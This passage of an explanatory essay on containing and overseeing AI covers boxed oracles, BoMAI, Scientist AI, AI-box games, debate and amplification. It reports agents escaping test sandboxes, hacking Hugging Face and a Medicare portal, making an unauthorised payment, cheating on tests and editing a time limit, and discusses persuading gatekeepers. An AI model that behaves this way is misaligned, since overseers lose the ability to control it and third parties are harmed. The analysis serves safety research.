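where |L| is the number of companies on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company actually achieves. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 for picking the best, 0.5 for the third best and 0 for the worst.

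This oracle can answer questions that a counterfactual one cannot, because people act on the answer before they judge it. They could ask which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, fund that project and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The judgement can be subjective. But the oracle now gains from making its answer come true. For example, if it names a company and investors rush to buy the shares, it has partly caused the rise it predicted.

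Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it, such as which of five bridges has the most corrosion. A question about which of five restaurants will be busiest on Saturday fails this test if the whole town reads the answer, because the answer could change where people eat.

The oracle must also care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might accept a low reward now to prepare for a harmful message spread over several answers. Separate oracles could cooperate in the same way. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits and want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They could get each half from a different oracle, but only if they can check the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the other. If they can judge only the complete answer, the two oracles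 could each contribute half of a dangerous message and both gain from it.

### A learner in a sealed room

Cohen and colleagues wanted an AI that could do any task a person can judge, using full sentences instead of a list. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is "myopic" because it considers only the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI receives zero reward for the remaining steps.

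BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the total reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward. Even if BoMAI could then take over the world, doing so wouldn't increase its reward.

The operator of this box eventually leaves with everything the AI has told them, whereas most boxes are meant to keep dangerous information in. The walls only have to hold that information until the AI's rewards are final, so they enclose the operator as well as the computer. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two nested concrete shells, with a near-vacuum in each of the two gaps between the layers and a Faraday cage around the outer shell. If the pressure rises in either gap, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation. They think a large company could afford this and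 that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode over to a human mentor, who chooses the actions, so that it can learn new things safely. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of consulting the mentor falls towards zero, and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof requires that BoMAI's set of possible world models includes the true one. This makes the algorithm impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

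### The theorem and its assumption about world models

The argument so far depends on BoMAI knowing how its reward works, but BoMAI has to learn this from experience. It might model its reward as whatever the operator types, or as whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. But under the second model, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

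Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI prefer models that use little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is ½, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. A model of the room doesn't have to simulate the outside world while the door is shut, and can compute what happened outside after the episode ends. A model in which outside events change the episode's reward has to simulate those events before it can output the reward, which should take extra memory.

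A model is benign if the reward in it does not depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in that episode. The theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards. It depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

The assumption is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Cohen and colleagues found that, across ten simulated control tasks, successful AI agents generally had wider neural networks when the task had more variables. However, the smallest networks for two walking tasks with 24 variables each had widths of 400 and 1,600. The comparison is also between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. The researchers do not claim to settle the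 matter. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) tightened the penalty so that it also counts a model's internal states, which can substitute for extra memory cells.

A harsher penalty also lowers the true model's starting weight, because that model needs memory too. The lower this weight, the longer BoMAI may depend on its mentor. The theorem also can't be used to work out how many episodes must pass before BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the world to make elaborate plans, but they present this as an intuition.

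### A persuasive answer is enough

The operator has to reward an answer before leaving the room, so BoMAI is rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Nobody can run a trial of a proposed cancer treatment during the episode, for example. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous. People could discover the fault later, return better informed, and spend an episode asking for the best argument against the next proposal.

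This seems too optimistic for some tasks. BoMAI has no reason either to cause or to avoid harm outside the box. It would earn full reward for proposing a treatment that looks excellent but damages the liver after ten years. People would need to test its proposals as carefully as they'd test a stranger's, and testing some of them would itself be dangerous.

The three designs score answers in different ways, each with a drawback. The low-bandwidth oracle is scored against events, which makes the score hard to fake but gives the oracle a reason to influence those events. A person in a sealed room scores BoMAI, which removes the reason to influence outside events but rewards BoMAI for being persuasive. The counterfactual oracle is scored against events it cannot influence, but people have to give up some of its answers.

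### Would a trained network have the intended objective?

BoMAI's objective is written into its program, which searches for the actions that bring the most reward in the episode. Developers of modern AI instead write a training rule that adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it scores well, and nobody writes down what the resulting network will pursue.

A short-horizon training rule should still help. Suppose a network can give up 0.1 points of reward today to gain 1 point tomorrow. If training counts both days, the trade gains 0.9 points overall, so training encourages it. If each day is a separate episode, the same trade loses 0.1 points, so training discourages it. Over many episodes, this should weaken any habit of giving up reward now for reward in later episodes.

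But a network with a long-term goal might also take the 0.1 points today, just as a misaligned agent might behave well in a test, and the training rule could not distinguish it from a network whose goal covered only today. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment can't show which kind of network training produces, because its network, with one small layer that predicts company profits, is too small to form plans of its own. Of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle depends less on which kind it is. If every item on the list is safe, a single choice is safe whatever the network's goal, though a series of choices might not be.

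Developers also seldom start from an untrained network. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a model trained to imitate human writing plausibly picks up human drives, such as self-preservation, before anyone gives it a task. Further training on people's approval then rewards the model for how its answers affect the reader. In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that AI agents had in recent months coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. We therefore can't assume that applying a short-horizon rule to such a model would leave it with short-horizon aims.

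### Scientist AI

Bengio proposes training an AI that has no goals. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched LawZero in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which set out the original plan for this "Scientist AI", argues that an agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have far fewer ways to act and no goals.

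Its central part is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a superintelligence that already had preferences. They want to train the boxed AI so that it is unlikely to develop preferences.

The training data separate what people have said from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The system records this as evidence that the company made the statement, and the Predictor must still work out whether the product is safe. The Predictor is meant to explain why people write what they do, including their goals and lies, without learning to write the same way.

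Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it depends only on a fixed set of data and the Predictor's starting assumptions. Developers must not reward a prediction based on what happened after they released it. They also cannot choose between two saved versions of the Predictor by comparing how well each did in use. They can add later events to the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations. This rule is demanding for a business, because a company that keeps the version its customers like best brings back some of the feedback that the rule forbids.

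The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. For the 26 companies, it could report that a published forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 7.8, which the counterfactual oracle could not do. For the shaky bank, where either forecast might come true, separate software around the Predictor would choose between them by written criteria that people can inspect. This software would also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

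### How strong is the case that the Predictor is safe?

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If untrained networks are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest fraction of any group that would be dangerous. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

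They expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a disaster requires the Predictor to underestimate the danger on 40 separate occasions, with a 50% chance each time. If the errors were independent, all 40 would occur about once in a trillion cases. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for bringing anything about, so the training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident.

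The errors might not be independent, since a network that had somehow acquired a goal could make all 40 for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that such networks are still rare among those with the same score, whatever causes the errors, and that C already covers any accidental tendency of training to find them. The mathematics is correct, but the argument then depends mostly on C. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and a single goal may be a simpler way to produce 40 matching errors than 40 coincidences. Nobody has measured C for a large network, so we don't yet know whether the theorem's conditions for a safe Predictor are met.

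Bengio and colleagues also don't provide a finished algorithm for separating statements from facts, though they specify what that step must achieve. Their proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

A Predictor is useful for forecasting and for scientific questions, but it doesn't carry out tasks, which many customers want. Its designers would meet this demand by placing it inside an agent. In an example from *AI Safety*, the agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates what the patch would do before it is installed. The proof does not cover the safety of such an agent. The Predictor would gain nothing whether or not the patch was installed, but it would still have to understand the patch well enough to notice any problem with it.

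## Will people keep a useful AI in its box?

A box only works while people keep it closed, and the more useful the AI is, the more reason they have to open it. The AI might persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. Its developers might also gradually widen its access for ordinary business reasons, without any persuasion from the AI.

### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who were sure they could refuse to release a boxed AI, whatever it said. He thought an AI far more intelligent than a person could make them want to release it, just by exchanging text. He offered to play the AI himself and talk with another player, the gatekeeper, in a private chat channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

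He played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean that July, when the payment was $20. He then wrote rules for future games. The AI player has to win by persuasion, so real bribes and threats are forbidden, and it doesn't count if the gatekeeper accidentally types the words that release the AI. The gatekeeper can resist in any way, even by refusing every request, but has to keep talking until the time is up and can't ask friends for advice. The players may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more.

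The AI player also decides how the imaginary world responds. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players must treat the cure as real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky played five games and Justin Corwin played 26. Both persuaded the gatekeeper to let the AI out in many games, but not all. Corwin sought out his gatekeepers and set no time limit, while Yudkowsky's had come to him.

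Later players have also had mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game in which the gatekeeper gave in, while *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a loss to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported one win in each role.

### What the games can tell us

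Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even five wins in five games would have been weak evidence of how often gatekeepers give in, since an AI player who wins 55% of the time would win all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Also, Yudkowsky would only play people who supported boxing and said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them, and these may not be the people a laboratory would choose as gatekeepers.

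But his opponents had claimed that nothing an AI said could change their minds, and one counterexample refutes that claim. The AI players were also only human, and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

Outsiders can't check whether the counterexamples are good, because Yudkowsky has never published the conversations. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them. That is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out whether the argument would work outside a game. A gatekeeper in a role-play loses only $10 or $20 by releasing the AI, and nobody gets hurt. Some might do it because it makes a better story. Hal Finney, who had read the rules, suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was.

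A real laboratory could also make the gatekeeper's job much easier. A commenter on one of the later games pointed out that a real gatekeeper could think about a plausible argument overnight and discuss it with others, which the game's rules forbid. The laboratory could require several people to agree before anyone widens the AI's access, including some who only read the transcripts and whom the AI doesn't know about. Yudkowsky listed committees among the variations that future players might try.

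A committee should be harder to persuade than one person, though less so if the same argument appeals to all its members. A committee also doesn't help if someone outside it can connect the AI to the internet. Yudkowsky's rules leave out this possibility, which he illustrates with "a night janitor with a cellphone".

### How persuasive are real AI systems?

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers set the conditions and count every result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one in his newsletter. The researchers paid people to take a quiz of trivia questions and forecasts about the near future, and gave a bonus to the most accurate person in each group. A persuader tried to steer each quiz taker towards a particular answer, which could be right or wrong. Some persuaders were people, who could earn a bonus for being effective. Others were language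 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024.

The language models were more persuasive than the people. The human persuaders had money at stake, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so AI may now be more persuasive than it was in the experiment.

The implications for a trained gatekeeper are less clear. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has good reason to listen to a well-informed partner, and loses little if the partner is wrong. A gatekeeper knows in advance that the AI may ask to be released, and has instructions to refuse. We therefore expect an AI to have much less success persuading a gatekeeper to release it than persuading someone to accept a quiz answer.

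But gatekeepers also have to answer many smaller questions that are more like the quiz. They may need to decide whether a program is safe to run, an alarm is false or an experiment needs another connection. If the AI knows more about these questions than the gatekeeper, it could get wider access without asking for release. Training a gatekeeper to refuse one dramatic request wouldn't help much. Narrow limits on the AI's channels help more, because they give it less opportunity to persuade the gatekeeper.

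### Why developers widen access

An AI that can only give advice leaves much of the work to its user. A travel assistant might recommend a flight, but the customer still has to check the price, enter the passport details and pay. If the assistant can browse the web and use the customer's card, it can do the whole job. An AI that writes code is more useful if it can also run the code and fix what doesn't work. Customers will pay more for these abilities, and each requires a wider channel out of the box.

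A developer may profit from letting an AI out of its box even when doing so is bad for everyone else. Suppose connecting an agent to the internet would earn its developer an extra $50 million a year, but also create a one in a thousand chance each year of an accident costing $200 billion. The expected cost is $200 million a year, four times the gain. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would therefore expect to make money by connecting the agent, even if it had estimated the risk correctly.

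Competition adds to the pressure to let an AI out of its box. If a rival offers a connected agent, a developer that keeps its own agent offline will lose customers to that rival, and those customers will take the risk anyway. Drexler expects that competitive AI will not be in a box at all.

Some rivals release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has compared how well these models and closed ones find and exploit security flaws. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that the open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances. If they do, a careful developer that withholds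 a dangerous ability will delay its spread by less than a year. That delay is still useful because defenders can use it to fix flaws.

Developers also learn from giving an AI more access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded that gradual deployment is valuable. This has some merit, since developers can't see how a model behaves outside a narrow box without letting it out. But the company learns about each failure by letting it happen, which is acceptable only if the failure is small enough to recover from.

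### Restraint, and its cost to users

Companies sometimes hold back a useful AI despite commercial pressure to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to more people working on defence.

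OpenAI also expected the safeguards to cause more "friction" at launch than it ultimately wanted, and said that it would try to reduce unnecessary interruptions and expand access. Some of the restrictions may well be too strict. But customers notice every interruption and not the accidents that restrictions prevent, so most of the complaints a company receives will favour loosening them.

Many of the people who deal with these interruptions are users rather than the developer's employees. If OpenAI's monitor flags a possibly unauthorised action by an Astra agent, it can pause the task and prompt the person using ChatGPT or Codex to review the action. That person is then a gatekeeper, but usually has no training for the role and wants to finish the task.

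Even with an accurate monitor, users could have to approve many harmless actions. If one task in a million involved real misbehaviour, and the monitor caught every case but also paused one legitimate task in a thousand, there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless actions may well approve a harmful one without reading it, so the AI wouldn't need to be persuasive. Some users even run their agents without any sandbox.

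### How developers isolated their models in 2026

Released agents have wide access because customers want it, but developers need to isolate models they are still training or testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company did this by running each agent's actions in a cloud sandbox and turning off internet access for some tasks. In most cases, OpenAI also intended the agents to work separately, with no way to communicate.

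In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got past this isolation without having to persuade anyone to let them out. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that the main cause was agents trying to cheat on the test. The test was hard, with 198 of its 898 tasks still unsolved by any OpenAI model before the incident. The agents left the box to get a better result, not to gain freedom, much like the score-seeking AI in the Super Mario example.

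OpenAI was running the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products had, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. *Path to Astra* reports that, judging by later tests, the safeguards on those products at the time would have prevented the incident. A developer therefore needs its strongest box during this kind of testing, when other protections are weakened.

People inside the company also missed a chance to act earlier. One team noticed some forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the leaders handling a related security problem didn't know how significant that access was. The company repaired the affected system and resumed the tests.

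ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, had left a testing sandbox. Both companies attributed much of the trouble to small operational mistakes that allowed online access, and to tasks that were too hard or even impossible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the heads of both companies had told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that they were committed to preventing AI from escaping human control. We have no reason to think they were insincere, but their commitment did not prevent these mistakes.

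After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under stricter requirements. By October, the company said it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). This box is much tighter than before, but developers will learn less about how an agent behaves on the real internet before customers start using it there.

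### How long it took to notice

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Forlini reports that most took place in May or June, and that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made an unauthorised payment to finish a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

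News of an agent's breach of an Australian government website took even longer to reach the people affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. The agent didn't have the usual safeguards of a public model.

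OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for security tips from the public, and staff there first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or still had access to the server.

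The harm in this case seems to have been small, and 19 cases are very few compared with billions of runs. But the delay would matter a great deal if an agent did something more serious, because developers can't close a leak they don't know about, and an agent could do a lot in 54 days. The number of known cases is also a minimum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, relies mostly on public reports for its database *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and it warns that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

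### A test against a well-defended network

Developers can correct mistakes in their settings and watch their agents more closely. It is less clear whether ordinary computer security can contain the newest models even without such mistakes. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike some of AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in for the models to find.

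Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that no human helped the models. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

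The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off their cybersecurity safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

The models were also breaking into a network rather than out of a box, but the skills are similar because both require finding flaws that the builders tried to remove. The builders have to find all the important flaws, while the AI may need only a few. We should therefore be doubtful about any box that consists mainly of a well-run company network.

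The result is weaker evidence about a small, formally verified kernel, or a channel that carries only a number from 1 to 16, because these give an AI far fewer places to look for a flaw. Active defenders would also make an escape harder if they noticed it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to get through Zero Energy, whereas OpenAI took weeks or months to find many of its own agents' incidents.

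## What makes an overseer strong enough?

OpenAI's security team identified the Medicare breach only after 54 days. An overseer that recognises a harmful action too late has still failed to contain the AI.

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water treatment plant and proposes to cut the chlorine dose by a third overnight. An overseer who is supposed to stop harmful actions has to be able to:

- see the relevant facts, such as the sensor readings that the agent relied on
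- understand the action, including what the agent's commands will make the pumps do
- judge the consequences, such as whether bacteria could multiply at the far end of the pipes
- do all this before the water leaves the plant
- stop the action, and have something safe to do instead.

An excellent water engineer would be little use as an overseer if the screen said only "dose optimised".

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, arrive at a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They say people need adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it and the ability to intervene in time. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making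 the experiments faster, and someone who read only the final results might have missed this.

Passi and Singh also point out that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. If people have to review every action, the agent loses much of its practical value.

People can easily overlook that an overseer needs a safe alternative to relying on the AI. At the water plant, the overseer can keep the old dose. In a 2025 essay on restricting what AIs are able to do, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the extreme example of an AI helping to fight a war. Its overseers might correctly suspect it of trying to take control and still find it dangerous to switch it off, because the enemy could then invade.

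### Agents that act on approval

In 2014, Christiano proposed making the overseer's judgement part of how an agent chooses its actions. In his example, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, whether or not anyone would approve.

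Christiano expected an approval-directed agent to be safer when people make mistakes. If developers give a goal-directed agent slightly the wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the mistake from them. If an approval-directed agent's overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent will just do careless work, which the overseer can notice and correct. Developers could also start with a simple agent and an ordinary human overseer and improve both gradually, without having to write down a goal that would still be safe for a superintelligence.

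Hugh's ratings have to allow for what Arthur doesn't know. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could instead rate a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0. Driving across still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

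Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, the overseer, so its decisions are limited by whichever of them has the worse judgement. In chess, it would play the moves that Hugh thinks are strong, even if it could find better ones. More seriously, Arthur searches for actions that Hugh will rate highly, and a wide enough search will find some that he rates highly by mistake. He might even approve something terrible because its description is persuasive. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes actions. The hope is that Hugh need only be slightly smarter, since he judges one action at a time and not the entire future.

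### Judging an AI that knows something its overseer doesn't

Even an overseer smarter than the agent can lack information that the agent has. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it more formally. An agent A takes an action y, whose true value to the overseer B is U(y). B can't measure U directly, so B gives A the reward B(y), its best estimate of U(y).

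If the agent can't predict the errors in that estimate, it will do best by choosing the action that is really most valuable. But if it knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't, it may be able to predict which actions the overseer will overrate, and it will earn more by choosing one of those.

In an early example, an AI has to create an original work of art but could copy an obscure painting instead. The overseer might know far more about art than the AI, but would have to search a vast number of paintings to find the one the AI copied. At the water plant, the agent might have learned that one chlorine sensor reads too high. An overseer that trusts the sensor could be a much better chemist than the agent and still approve a dose that is too low.

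The overseer could make up for this with greater ability, for instance by working out from other data that the sensor must be faulty. It may therefore need to be considerably more capable than the AI it judges. LessWrong's entry on *informed oversight* discusses letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes as well as its action, so that it can use everything the agent knows. This requires the overseer to understand something about how the agent thinks, which is difficult with a neural network because its calculations consist of huge quantities of numbers. Many models also write out their reasoning in words, which are much easier to read but might leave out the fact that mattered.

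*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets a demanding target for what it calls amplified oversight. The overseer should judge the AI's output as accurately as a person would if they understood all the AI's reasons for it. A Go player who disliked a move by the program AlphaGo would have to know why AlphaGo chose it before deciding it was a mistake.

### When is checking easier than doing?

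A weaker party can supervise a stronger one if checking a piece of work is much easier than producing it. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens for larger numbers. An ordinary computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but it has no known practical way to recover them from the product. Someone with a laptop could therefore reliably check a superintelligence's work on this task.

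This advantage disappears in some other tasks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a move chosen by AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than any person. Nobody can judge that move directly without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero, because its quality depends on everything that could follow.

Even within a single task, some conclusions are easier to check than others. A programmer can prove that a program has a bug by running it on an input that triggers the bug, but searching for a week without finding one doesn't prove that there are none. An overseer who approves an action usually needs the harder conclusion, that nothing is seriously wrong with it.

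Oversight has one advantage over boxing here. Carlsmith notes that an overseer only has to recognise a harmful action while it is happening, whereas the builders of a box have to find and block every route in advance. He imagines a skilled thief who takes a job guarding a painting. The thief might understand any one method of stealing it but still be unable to block them all, because there are too many.

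### Working with copies of an earlier AI

If a task is too hard to check as a whole, an overseer may be able to divide it into parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into smaller questions.
2. Copies of the current AI answer the smaller questions.
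3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The AI trains on the combined answers until it can give similar answers by itself.
5. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved AI.

At first the AI's answers are useless, so it learns only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it can answer those, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones. For example, a person who has to find the biggest risks in a hundred-page engineering design could give each section to a different copy of the AI, then ask questions about how the sections fit together.

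The work behind each answer grows quickly. If the person always asks five smaller questions, an answer in the second round draws on 6 pieces of human-level thinking, one by the person and five by the copies. An answer in the third round draws on 31 (1 + 5 × 6), and one in the fifth draws on 781. Christiano and colleagues hope the resulting AI will approximate an exponentially large team of people. An overseer with that much help might be able to judge an AI that no individual could judge alone.

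Mistakes could accumulate in the same way. If all 781 pieces have to be right and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the final answer has only a 46% chance of being right. People can reduce the risk of error by asking questions in several ways and comparing the answers, but each answer then takes more work.

The method also depends on people being able to divide the tasks that matter into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest distance between two points in a network, and the AI learned to solve them almost as quickly as when it was trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program divided up the problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests don't show whether people can do the same for complicated real tasks. For example, someone reviewing a novel scientific theory might not know which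 smaller questions to ask.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed using a second AI to point out what the overseer has missed. In their debate game, two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person who asks two AIs where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first AI points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point that the debaters still dispute, without comparing every destination or having to think of the passport problem.

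The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources that a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They then ask what this judge can find out with different kinds of help:

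| What the judge does | Problems it can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Those it can solve in polynomial time | P |
| Checks an answer from one AI | Those with a proof it can check in polynomial time | NP |
| Judges a debate with polynomially many turns | Those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes | PSPACE |

According to a theorem about debate, the judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play as well as possible. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

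For example, suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are actually 78,498. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. At least one of them must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to divide it again. After about 20 divisions, only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong, without having counted the primes.

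A debate can also save the judge a great deal of time. Suppose Alice writes out every step of a computation by a circuit with s logic gates, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits to locate and check that step. For a circuit with about a million gates (2²⁰), that is 23 bits.

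These results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could count the primes up to a million on an ordinary computer, but for much larger ranges he couldn't tell which half contained the error. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies, and say that experiments have to establish whether lying is harder for any particular kind of question.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

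A dishonest debater could make an argument in which the error is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this obfuscated arguments problem with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to show which one, he would have to factor the number. Under the original rules, he would probably pick a range with no factor in it and lose.

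In the new version, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with the claim she picked, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

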